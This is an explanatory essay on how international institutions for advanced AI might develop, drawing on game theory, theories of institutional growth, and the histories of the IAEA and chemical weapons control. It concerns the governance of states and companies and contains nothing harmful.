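# How international institutions for advanced AI develop, and what triggers new ones

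## What an international body for AI does, and how complete it can be

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their more capable successors. A small number of companies in a few countries build them, and people in nearly every country use them. Since 2019 governments have begun to coordinate on AI through statements of principle, summits, expert panels, networks of testing institutes and talks between pairs of states. These initial arrangements are light, with few staff and no power to compel a government or company to do anything. Nuclear energy and civil aviation, by contrast, each have a mature body, meaning a lasting international organisation with its own staff, budget and mandate, and some means of checking or enforcing what its members agreed.

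It is uncertain whether AI will follow the same course, and this raises three questions. Must the initial arrangements grow into mature bodies, or are they sufficient as they are? What could mature bodies for advanced AI look like? What would trigger their creation? A trigger is an event or finding that leads states to create a new body or enlarge an old one. Some triggers are focusing events, which are sudden and visible harms or near-misses that put a problem at the top of political agendas. Others could be capability thresholds, which are measured levels of AI ability at which governments have agreed to respond.

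### Declarations, networks, informal bodies and treaty organisations

Scholars of international relations use "institution" for any explicit arrangement that governs how states deal with one another, including diplomatic immunity. They usually reserve "organisation" for a body that states create and meet in. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, applies both to treaty organisations such as the World Health Organization, small offices that serve a single treaty, and loose groupings such as the G7.

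The simplest form is a declaration, a text in which states make a public commitment. It can exist without a body to administer it, and it is soft law, meaning the commitment is not legally binding. Mathias Forteau, who studies such agreements for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, noted in 2024 that their non-binding character does not rule out every legal effect. The commission is still working out what those effects are. Reporting for its drafting committee in June, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions that the full commission had yet to adopt.

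In a network, officials below the top political level, such as regulators or the staff of testing institutes, exchange methods and settle technical questions. They cannot make broad political commitments for their countries, so Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, left networks out of their count of informal organisations. By their definition, an informal organisation has at least three member states, meets repeatedly, and brings together leaders, ministers or others who can commit their governments. It has no treaty and no permanent secretariat (standing staff). The G20 is one example, and its rotating chair supplies temporary staff. Informal rules can still be exact. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply a common export policy to a detailed list of equipment, though no treaty binds them to do so.

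A treaty organisation is founded on a treaty that its members ratify, and it has a headquarters and a permanent secretariat. In practice the secretariat may distinguish it more than the treaty does. Secretariat staff keep work going between meetings and can act as a neutral party when members distrust one another. They can also develop aims of their own, and governments that guard their autonomy may prefer not to have a secretariat.

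Many cases fall between these forms. Vabulas and Snidal identified 149 informal bodies but also listed 235 close calls, and they pointed to bodies that have a secretariat or a treaty but not both. AI already has what scholars call a regime complex, in which several institutions overlap on one subject and no single body is in charge.

### Why AI raises problems across borders

An AI model trained in one country can cause damage in another. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described this as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. Their examples included systems able to reinvent dangerous chemicals and the possibility of powerful cyberweapons made by AI. A government therefore cannot fully protect its people by regulating only its own companies, because foreign products and the effects of foreign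 accidents can still reach them.

The number of possible sources of harm also grows. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of the compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems) needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Meanwhile, the cost of the most advanced systems is rising, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. A few countries may therefore be enough for an agreement about the newest systems, but an agreement about a capability that is some years old may need nearly every country.

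Competition between states makes restraint harder. A government that slows its own companies for safety bears the economic and military losses alone, and its rivals may move ahead. Ho and colleagues observed that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness, and thought this pressure might grow as AI improved. They thought states might eventually need agreements that outsiders can monitor, but expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. They saw more promise in agreements that address smaller rivalries, and in major powers' shared interest in safe systems.

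Developers may withhold products from countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, because compliance costs money and they fear their technology will be misused or stolen. The UN AI Advisory Body found that standards organisations have no agreed definitions of even basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency.

Access to AI and to the talks about it is also unequal. The Advisory Body knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, a sum beyond most firms and many public budgets. It also examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. The sample left out the UN's own resolutions on AI, so the figure measures exclusion from these smaller initiatives, not from all discussion of AI.

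These problems do not all call for the same kind of body. Ho and colleagues matched each aim to the functions that would serve it. Spreading the benefits of AI requires a shared assessment of opportunities and programmes that give access. Harmonising regulation requires common standards and help in applying them. In their scheme, neither aim requires monitoring compliance, though safe development might. They gave a definite yes to monitoring and to control over inputs such as compute only for rivalry between states. The argument for inspectors therefore rests mainly on this rivalry and on the more severe risks. Someone who cares mainly about access or trade could reasonably accept a body with far fewer powers.

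A problem that crosses borders does not necessarily need a new organisation, and *International AI Institutions* describes other routes. Large jurisdictions can regulate alone and rely on the effects abroad, as the United States does with export controls on chips. States can also apply existing international law to AI or adapt existing organisations. The review focuses on new institutions but notes that recent trends in global governance have often pushed states towards extending old norms and adapting old bodies.

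### The ladder of functions

The most widely useful list of tasks for an international AI body comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023. The report ranks seven functions by what it calls institutional "hardness", with the softest at the bottom. It also breaks them into fifteen smaller tasks and gives a possible time for setting up each. The table combines the ranking, the explanations and the times.

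| Step | Function | What it involves | Possible time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizon scanning and scientific consensus | Independent expert assessments of where AI is heading, perhaps every six months | 6–12 months |
| 2 | Compatible rules that respect international norms | Comparing and harmonising national policies under a framework endorsed at the UN | 6–24 months |
| 3 | Standards, safety and risk management | Common standards, and links between national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
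| 4 | Help with development and use | Liability rules, dispute resolution, model testing across borders | 12–24 months |
| 5 | Collaboration on data, compute and talent | Shared datasets, computing and training for development goals | 12–24 months |
| 6 | Reporting and peer review | Monitoring risks, reporting incidents, coordinating emergency response | 36 months |
| 7 | Norms, compliance and accountability | Binding or non-binding norms, reports by states, verification | 24–36 months |

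The ranking and the explanations do not fully match. The diagram gives step six the mild label "reporting and peer review", but the text assigns it a global capacity to respond to emergencies, and the task list for that capacity includes "off-switches". Step six, not step seven, also contains the task called enforcement, by which the UN AI Advisory Body meant schemes for mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability. Of these, only liability clearly imposes a cost on anyone. The task list does not include stronger enforcement, in which states punish a broken commitment by closing markets or withholding technology, although the Advisory Body did not rule out a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

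Hardness also combines two kinds of requirement, since steps four and five need money, equipment and goodwill, while the top two need authority over governments and companies. A large research fund could operate at the fifth step without authority over anyone. The ladder is better read as a list of options in rough order of political difficulty than as a sequence that every body must follow, and the Advisory Body itself allowed for a network of institutions that would divide the functions. It did not explain how it chose its timelines. Counted from publication, the 36 months end in December 2026, and no global body yet verifies or enforces rules for advanced AI.

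Governments, companies and civil society groups that commented on the interim report largely agreed that the functions were needed, but were cautious about the harder ones. According to the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, they said that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that the case for building these harder functions into an institution "was not yet made".

### Six dimensions of completeness

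Two bodies on the same step can differ greatly in what they can accomplish, so a description of each should cover its means as well as its tasks. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a starting point for international rules. It considers how far an arrangement legally binds states (obligation), how exactly it defines the required conduct (precision), and how much authority it gives third parties to interpret and apply the rules (delegation). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The World Bank has considerable administrative authority but imposes few precise legal duties on states.

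If we add membership and resources to these ideas, and separate verification from enforcement, we have six dimensions for comparing AI bodies. Verification means that others check whether a state or company keeps its commitments. Enforcement means penalizing those that do not. The table uses the six dimensions to compare a panel that only writes reports with an agency that inspects. The agency is a simplified type, while the panel resembles the one the Advisory Body recommended in 2024, with unpaid experts and an annual report.

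| Dimension | What it measures | Panel that writes reports | Agency that inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Whether states have legal duties, and how exact these are | A founding mandate that gives states no duties about AI | A ratified treaty with precise duties |
| Membership | Which states take part, and whether the main AI powers are among them | Experts from many countries, serving as individuals | States, including those that host the leading companies |
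| Staff and money | The size and permanence of the secretariat and budget | Volunteers and a small support office | Full-time inspectors and engineers, with assured funds |
| Mandate | Which functions the body may perform | Step one of the ladder | Chiefly steps three, six and seven |
| Verification | How anyone checks compliance | None; the panel uses public and volunteered information | Access to records, systems and sites |
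| Enforcement | What a violator stands to lose | Reputation at most | Access to markets or technology, if members agree |

Suppose governments have agreed that companies will test advanced models for their ability to help with biological weapons, and a company skips the test. The panel's experts can read what the company has published and ask it for more. If it declines, they can write in their next report that the evidence is missing. After that, the experts can do nothing more, whether or not governments act.

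An inspecting agency's process is longer and can fail at more points. The company's home state must have joined the treaty and passed a law that makes the test compulsory. The agency must have a mandate that covers this kind of model, and it must employ people who can read test records and repeat the test. Its inspectors then compare the company's records with what the state declared and report what they find. If they find a violation, other members can restrict the company's sales or its supply of chips until it complies. Without the domestic law, the inspectors may never gain access to the company. Without an agreed penalty, a finding of violation has little more force than a critical paragraph from the panel, though it would rest on better evidence.

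The agency is more complete, but not necessarily more effective. Abbott and colleagues defined legalization by the features of rules and procedures, not by whether states obey them, so that researchers could ask whether stronger legal form improves compliance. Similarly, a well-staffed agency may fail if an important state refuses to join. A modest panel may supply the shared understanding that states need before they will negotiate a treaty.

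It is also unclear how far one dimension depends on another. The comments on the interim report treated a treaty as a precondition for the harder functions. But in its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body pointed to international finance, where the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force promote compliance without treaties. If AI governance could follow that example, a body might gain real means of pressure even with a weak legal basis.

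In 2024 the Advisory Body recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It decided against proposing an agency with verification and enforcement powers, partly because member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It added that such an agency might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, and that because AI develops quickly, a response that waits for the threat to emerge may come too late.

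## Theories of why international institutions grow, and when they need not

Whether a light arrangement can last depends largely on what its members could gain by breaking it. Political scientists often study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to follow the same rule and nobody gains by departing from it alone. If testing institutes in ten countries agree on a format for reporting results, an institute that invents its own only makes its work harder for others to use. In a collaboration problem, each party does best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to an AI race, but each would most like to race while the other holds back.

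Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, connected this difference to the form institutions take. A convention is enough for coordination, because the agreement enforces itself. Collaboration requires ways to detect cheating and secure compliance, so Stein expected it to produce more formal institutions. Stein counted an agreement as self-enforcing only if defecting hurts the defector immediately, without anyone retaliating. A driver who runs a red light risks a crash at that moment, but a government that secretly exceeds a limit on AI training loses nothing until someone finds out.

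Common technical standards mostly pass this test, so a network or a standards committee can maintain them indefinitely. Members may disagree over whose standard to adopt, but once they have chosen, nobody has a reason to leave. However, much depends on how burdensome compliance is. A shared reporting format is easy to follow. A shared rule that delays every new model by three months is a heavy burden, and a government could quietly exempt its own companies. Both belong under "standards" in the UN AI Advisory Body's list of functions, but only the delay rule would need monitoring.

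Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting problems into these two categories. States almost always have to bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce the one they choose, so most real cases involve both problems. Stein also allowed for mixed cases, in which only some of the parties have a reason to cheat. An agreement then restrains those parties and reassures the rest. Advanced AI may be such a case, since only a few countries host the leading companies. Those countries would accept limits, while the others would mainly need evidence that the limits are being followed.

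### How fast others must detect cheating

The usual model of collaboration is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states choose in every period whether to hold back their AI development or race. If both hold back, each receives R. If both race, each receives P. A state that races while the other holds back receives T, where T > R > P. Each state values a payoff one period away at d times the same payoff now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. Cheating stays hidden for k periods. Once the other state discovers it, both race forever.

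A state that keeps the agreement receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A cheat receives T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint holds if keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as cheating, and the algebra reduces to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5. If detection takes six periods, d^k is 0.53 and restraint holds, because keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating is worth 28.7. If detection takes seven periods, d^k falls to 0.48, cheating is worth 30.9 and the agreement fails. The table shows how the longest tolerable delay changes with the payoffs.

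| Case | T | R | P | d | Longest delay at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Cheating pays more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| A mutual race does more harm | 5 | 3 | −5 | 0.9 | 15 periods |
| States care less about the future | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 periods |

These numbers are only illustrations, and a period could be a week or a year. But the case in which cheating brings a larger gain is a real concern for AI. If a few months of undisturbed progress become far more valuable than they are now, an inspection schedule that once deterred cheating will stop doing so, even though the inspectors work as well as before. Monitoring would have to become faster to keep the same agreement in place.

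Fearon's version of the game allows for deals that favour one side. A state keeps such a deal if rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)], where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ is the delay before detection, a is its payoff from cheating, z is its payoff from the deal, and c is what it suffers when cooperation collapses. Both states must meet this condition. If they would suffer equally from a collapse, the one with the worse terms is more likely to cheat. A state that would suffer little can refuse any deal that does not favour it. So if one country is confident of winning an AI race, the only enforceable agreements may be those that favour it.

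The condition limits how long detection may take, whoever does it, so a collaboration problem does not necessarily need an international organisation. States can sometimes monitor each other with their own equipment. Fearon gave the example of satellites, which made some arms control treaties feasible for the first time. Inspectors from a common body become necessary when national means are too slow, or when other members do not trust what one state reports about another. The satellite example also suggests that agreements can be triggered without a disaster, since a new way of checking compliance can make possible a deal that states previously had no reason to discuss. Fearon listed new scientific knowledge and changes in domestic politics as other events with this effect.

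When states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no incentive to negotiate seriously. Serious negotiations therefore tend to occur where monitoring and enforcement are probably manageable, so past treaties may make these problems seem easier than they are. For the same reason, a lack of ambitious talks about AI does not show that governments see no danger, since they may doubt that they could detect violations.

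Better enforcement does not remove every obstacle to agreement, because states bargain harder over a deal that will last. Fearon modelled the bargaining as a contest in which two states hold out for different deals until one gives in. Let x and y be the values of the two deals to the first state, with x the larger, let c₁ and c₂ be what each side loses by going without a deal, and let r be the rate at which both discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, their expected wait is (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]). With x = 0.7, y = 0.3, c₁ = c₂ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, they wait 2.5 periods on average. If they are more patient and r is 0.05, they wait five. Patient states are better at keeping agreements, but they also hold out longer for good terms.

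### What the game leaves out

The threat to race forever deters cheating only if the injured state can still race effectively. In AI, a state that cheats might gain a lead that nobody can close, and retaliation would then come too late whatever the value of d. Stein doubted for a similar reason that repetition alone produces cooperation between states. States can disappear, so they cannot treat the game as endless. The stakes are also often so high that fear of exploitation leads states to defect unless they have an explicit agreement. If this objection is right, monitoring is more important but also less likely to be sufficient.

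The model also assumes that detection is certain after k periods and that there are no false alarms. Real inspectors will miss some violations and mistake some innocent activity for violations. If one mistaken accusation ended cooperation permanently, even states that wanted to comply might hesitate to join. A standing body could examine the evidence before anyone retaliates, which is a reason to have a secretariat even when states can do much of the monitoring themselves.

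Finally, the players in the game are states, and each knows what it is doing. But companies do most of the frontier training, and a government may not know that a company on its territory has broken a rule, and may want different things from the company. An agreement between governments would then depend on each government's ability to supervise its companies, and the game does not include that supervision.

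### Why bodies expand once they exist

States may not create monitoring even where they need it. Several theories describe how institutions gain functions gradually, often without anyone deciding to build a large organisation.

Ernst Haas developed the theory of spillover in the 1950s to explain European integration. In 1952 six countries formed a common market for coal and steel. Such a market works poorly if, for example, each country sets its own transport policy, so integrating one sector created pressure to integrate others. By 1958 the six had added a general economic community and an atomic energy community. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) describes two further mechanisms. Business groups, unions and officials who deal regularly with the new central institutions begin to look to them for solutions. The institutions' staff also broker bargains in which governments trade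 concessions, and extend their own mandate in the process.

Haas first thought spillover was automatic and predicted a European political community within about twelve years. Then in 1965–66 President de Gaulle of France effectively paralysed the Community in the "empty chair" crisis, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared the theory obsolete. It regained support when integration resumed in the 1980s. Niemann and Schmitter accept that it is not a general theory, since it presumes fairly developed economies and democratic governments and does not explain how integration begins. An encyclopedia article, *International Integration*, adds that there is "nothing inevitable" about spillover. People who notice an institution taking on unintended tasks may welcome this or cut back their original aims to stop it. The article also rated joint defence as less prone to spillover than common markets.

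In AI, the theory best fits networks of testing institutes. Institutes that compare results may first need common definitions, then access to the same models, then rules to protect company secrets. The theory fits rival military powers much less well, because their governments lack the shared economic interests that drove European integration and may see each new task given to a common body as a security risk.

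Path dependence is a broader idea. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, described it as a process of increasing returns, in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more attractive. Pierson thought politics especially prone to this. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes four reasons: politics relies on collective action, contains many institutions, allows the powerful to use authority to gain more power, and is complex and opaque.

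Early choices can pass from one treaty to another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, trace the use of targets and timetables from a convention on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, then to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and most countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, expected something similar in AI, where the first specialised institutions would constrain or speed up whatever came later. But path dependence can explain both why a body keeps gaining powers and why a summit series remains a summit series, so it is more useful as a warning about early design than as a way to forecast growth.

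James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen call it "layering" when people add new rules on top of old ones without removing them. They expect it where defenders of the existing rules can block repeal but not additions. An international body might gain a reporting duty one year and a review procedure some years later, until it works quite differently from how its founders intended. The theory describes how institutions change better than it explains why. Layers can also accumulate without adding authority. A summit that creates another working group every year grows, but may gain no influence over companies.

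Tana Johnson argued that the staff of existing international organisations help to design new ones and often make them harder for governments to control. Haas saw a similar mechanism in Brussels, but Johnson's extends to the creation of whole new bodies. It depends on staff with expertise and some independence, and early AI arrangements have few. A rotating summit host has little reason to plan an organisation for the next decade. If Johnson is right, proposals for new AI bodies are more likely to come from organisations that already have a secretariat, such as UN agencies, though governments can still refuse to pay for the new bodies.

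### A new body as the last resort

These theories mostly describe what happens inside an institution, but governments facing a new problem can also choose among institutions. *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013) sets out the order in which they try the options. States first use the institution that already handles such matters. If it is unsatisfactory, they select another existing one. If none fits, they change an existing one, and they create a new one only if that fails.

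The order follows from Jupille and colleagues' assumption that states have limited foresight and stop at the first option that is good enough. In much of the earlier theory, states compare every possible design and choose the best. When SARS appeared, for example, the World Health Organization was the obvious place to take it. A trade dispute in North America might go either to the regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so governments would compete over the choice of forum. Revising an institution's founding treaty counts as changing it. Creating a new institution is rare, slow and most likely after a major crisis or the breakdown of an existing system.

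Early AI diplomacy includes a good example of selection, in which, as Cihon and colleagues describe it, failure in one forum led governments to another existing forum. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, its supporters took the negotiations to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that already had staff and a programme of work on AI.

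Limited foresight may also make some agreements easier. Jupille and colleagues note that states bargain less hard when they cannot tell who will gain from a rule. This suggests that it is better to negotiate about an AI capability before anyone knows which country will lead in it. But limited foresight can also cause states to miss agreements that would benefit everyone.

This model is difficult to use for predicting what will happen to AI bodies, for two reasons. First, it depends on a threshold of acceptable performance, and unless we specify that threshold beforehand, we can explain any outcome by saying that governments were or were not satisfied. Second, it may exaggerate how hard it is to start afresh. Stix argued that building a specialised institution can be quicker and cheaper than using up time and goodwill to reform an unsuitable one. That is plausible for a small technical institute,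 but less so for a treaty organisation with inspectors, because the states whose companies it would inspect would have to ratify the treaty.

### Few members or many

If states do create a body, they must decide whom to admit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), observed that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders hope to include eventually. They argued that this can be rational, because a small group of committed states can agree on stricter rules and admit others later.

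Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrated the argument that admitting reluctant states weakens a common rule for everyone. In his example, eleven states vote on a common limit for pollution. State 1 is the most willing to cut pollution and state 11 the least. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, they adopt the limit state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 join, they adopt the stricter limit state 3 prefers.

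But this result depends on every member having the same limit. In Gilligan's model, a proposer can offer each state different terms, which the invited states accept or reject, and the trade-off disappears. A reluctant state can join with a small cut while the committed states still make large ones. Many agreements work this way. The Kyoto Protocol set separate emission levels for its members, and the Montreal Protocol came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. For such problems, Gilligan recommended inviting widely, because excluding states reduces the number that cooperate and brings no benefit.

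Some AI rules could vary between countries, such as how much each contributes to a research fund or when it must set up a testing institute. Rules meant to prevent the release of a model that can help people make biological weapons could not vary much, because one country with lax rules may be enough to defeat that aim. A small club that excluded the lax country would not reduce the danger. The agreement needs every state that can produce such a model, but no others, so its founders should identify those states before deciding how many members to seek.

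Another approach is to begin with many states and modest commitments. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) argued that soft law is easier to negotiate and lets states learn about a problem before they bind themselves. It may lead to hard law, but it can also be enough on its own. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites the example of human rights, where governments deliberately began with wide participation and shallow obligations.

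Starting with a broad membership carries a risk. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises the possibility that a body becomes less effective as it admits members, even if there was no trade-off between breadth and depth when it was founded. Where decisions require consensus, every new member can block later attempts to make the rules stricter. A broad AI forum may therefore be poorly suited to negotiating inspections, even if it is a good place to build common understanding. Its founders could reduce this problem by letting smaller groups of members take on extra duties without everyone's consent.

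### One central body or several

This leaves open whether AI needs a single central organisation. Cihon and colleagues examined the question by comparing AI with trade, the environment and other fields, and their paper contains many of the arguments against a central body. They thought a well-designed one with a manageable mandate could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design might be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

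Their strongest arguments for centralisation are that a single body can have more power and be less costly to take part in. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules. A single body also spares poorer governments and civil society groups from following many separate meetings. Separate regimes can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although these are potent greenhouse gases, and its members needed decades to agree on an amendment to phase them down.

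However, central institutions are slow to establish. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, while AI can change greatly in one year. Central institutions can also be brittle. A company or government that wants to influence the rules has only one organisation to capture, and if a flagship body fails publicly, it could discredit better proposals later. An ineffective body that survives may be even worse, since governments can cite it as a reason not to build anything else. Several institutions are less likely to fail all at once. Cihon and colleagues acknowledged that renegotiation dates, sunset clauses and modular agreements could make a central body more adaptable.

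They found that other considerations could favour either side. Having several forums lets governments and campaigners escape a deadlock, as supporters of a ban on landmines did by negotiating their own treaty. It also helps powerful states move an issue to wherever they expect to win. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries shifted talks on intellectual property between organisations over the protests of developing countries. Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without a central authority. Trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO this way, but it took decades.

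In 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the existing AI institutions before deciding. They wanted researchers to measure whether the institutions' rules contradicted each other, whether the institutions took steps to complement each other, and whether they filled gaps on their own initiative. This approach is sensible for standards, where a few years of confusion are tolerable, but riskier for mutual restraint between rivals. The repeated game gives no reason to think that several overlapping bodies will detect cheating quickly enough, and a failure to do so may not leave time for a better design.

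Matthijs Maas, one of the three, developed the case for working with a regime complex in the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Chesterman, who reviewed it in 2026, reports that Maas rejects both the idea that technology determines the outcome and the search for a single institutional blueprint. Overlapping institutions allow governments to experiment, learn from each other and accommodate different political systems. Maas would have these institutions focus on AI capabilities, since bans on techniques rarely correspond to identifiable harms. He also offers criteria for judging whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent.

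Chesterman thinks this leaves out the people who would have to do the building. Maas uses "we" more than 400 times, sometimes to call for action, but states, international organisations and companies have different kinds of power and often little reason to use it for a common purpose. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed themselves to make their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. In Chesterman's view, institutional design cannot be separated from this distribution of power. Chesterman saw this problem himself as principal researcher for the UN AI Advisory Body while it drafted its final report.

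The critique gives no reason to prefer a central organisation to a regime complex, since companies could disregard either. Cihon and colleagues had made a related point in the earlier paper, warning that the main obstacle might be geopolitical and that the International Monetary Fund and World Bank may owe their authority more to American support than to their central structure. Chesterman adds companies to the argument, which matters for anyone who hopes that monitoring will ensure restraint. An agreement between two governments can fail even if both intend to keep it, because neither has enough control over what happens inside the laboratories.

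A few governments still have real power over AI companies and their supplies. Chesterman notes that American export controls on advanced chips have restricted who can develop frontier systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration also introduced controls on the weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training) of certain closed models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. Because so few governments have this power, an effective agreement might need only a few signatories, though a change of government in one of them could undo it.

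## Arrangements that grew into full organisations

In nuclear energy, chemical weapons, satellite communications and trade, governments began with a weak or provisional arrangement and ended with a mature organisation. We can compare these histories by asking what the first arrangement could do, what caused governments to expand it, how long that took, and which of the six dimensions of completeness changed.

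### Nuclear energy

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would manage every installation able to produce nuclear weapons, inspect research facilities and punish violators. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the plan did not set a date for the United States to destroy its weapons, and the Soviet Union, fearing an American monopoly, blocked it.

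*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe describe the first years after the war as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

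On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a less powerful agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. In *Looking back*, an essay for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer recalled that its chief purpose was still to reverse the arms race. The two superpowers would give up fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, until neither had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. Fischer counted four main tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency, and none looked likely to begin soon when it opened.

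Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in just over three and a half years. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 1954, and 81 nations met in New York in September 1956 to settle the statute. The encyclopedia article *The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* reports that most of the amendments they adopted came from countries without nuclear technology. The 81 nations approved the statute unanimously on 23 October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016).

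The IAEA was a treaty organisation from the start, with a secretariat and a legal right to inspect. But the right covered only material and equipment that states obtained through the Agency or chose to submit, so a country that built its own reactor could keep inspectors out.

It took more than twelve years to close that gap. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* traces the change to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which the Agency's central task moved from promoting nuclear energy to supervising it. President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s probably helped too. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviewed, argued that the superpowers could agree only when each was vulnerable to the other and both would gain from preventing others from getting the weapons.

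The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA checks, known as full-scope safeguards. The Agency already had inspectors, and it did not need a new statute because the duty came from a separate treaty. Each state still had to conclude its own agreement with the Agency, and twelve had not done so as late as December 2018, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

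Iraq had accepted full-scope safeguards, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a Security Council resolution found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. They checked the material Iraq declared and had little means of looking for what it left out.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement under which states report more of their nuclear activities, admit inspectors to more places at short notice and allow environmental sampling. By the end of 2018 the IAEA was applying both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 129 countries, and had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 70 of them.

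Between 1957 and 1997, the legal duties and the verification changed most, while enforcement hardly changed. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The larger inspection mandate has also caused disputes over money. In July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave technical help dependent on extra contributions. Iran has an interest in this argument because the Agency inspects its programme, but many countries did join mainly for the technical help.

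### Chemical weapons

Governments banned the use of gas in war long before they agreed to check compliance. At The Hague in 1899 they renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, and a Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited poisoned weapons. Neither text created a body to administer it. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which the 1899 wording about projectiles did not clearly cover, and both sides used gas for the rest of the war.

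The Geneva Protocol of 1925 extended the ban to all use of chemical weapons in war. States could still make and store them, many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and there were no inspectors. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the Protocol. Of the six dimensions, the Protocol had a legal basis and a wide membership but almost nothing else for decades.

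Several changes in the 1980s made a stronger treaty possible. In 1984 the United States presented a draft under which any member could demand a short-notice inspection of another, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory inspections on demand. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 showed how little protection the Protocol gave. When the Cold War ended, the two largest owners saw less military value in their stocks.

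Chemical companies also helped work out inspection rules that would protect their commercial secrets, and governments tested the rules in trial inspections. This work may have mattered as much as the attacks, because a treaty that let inspectors into thousands of private plants would have been hard to ratify over the industry's opposition. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since an inspector would need access to systems that the developers treat as trade secrets.

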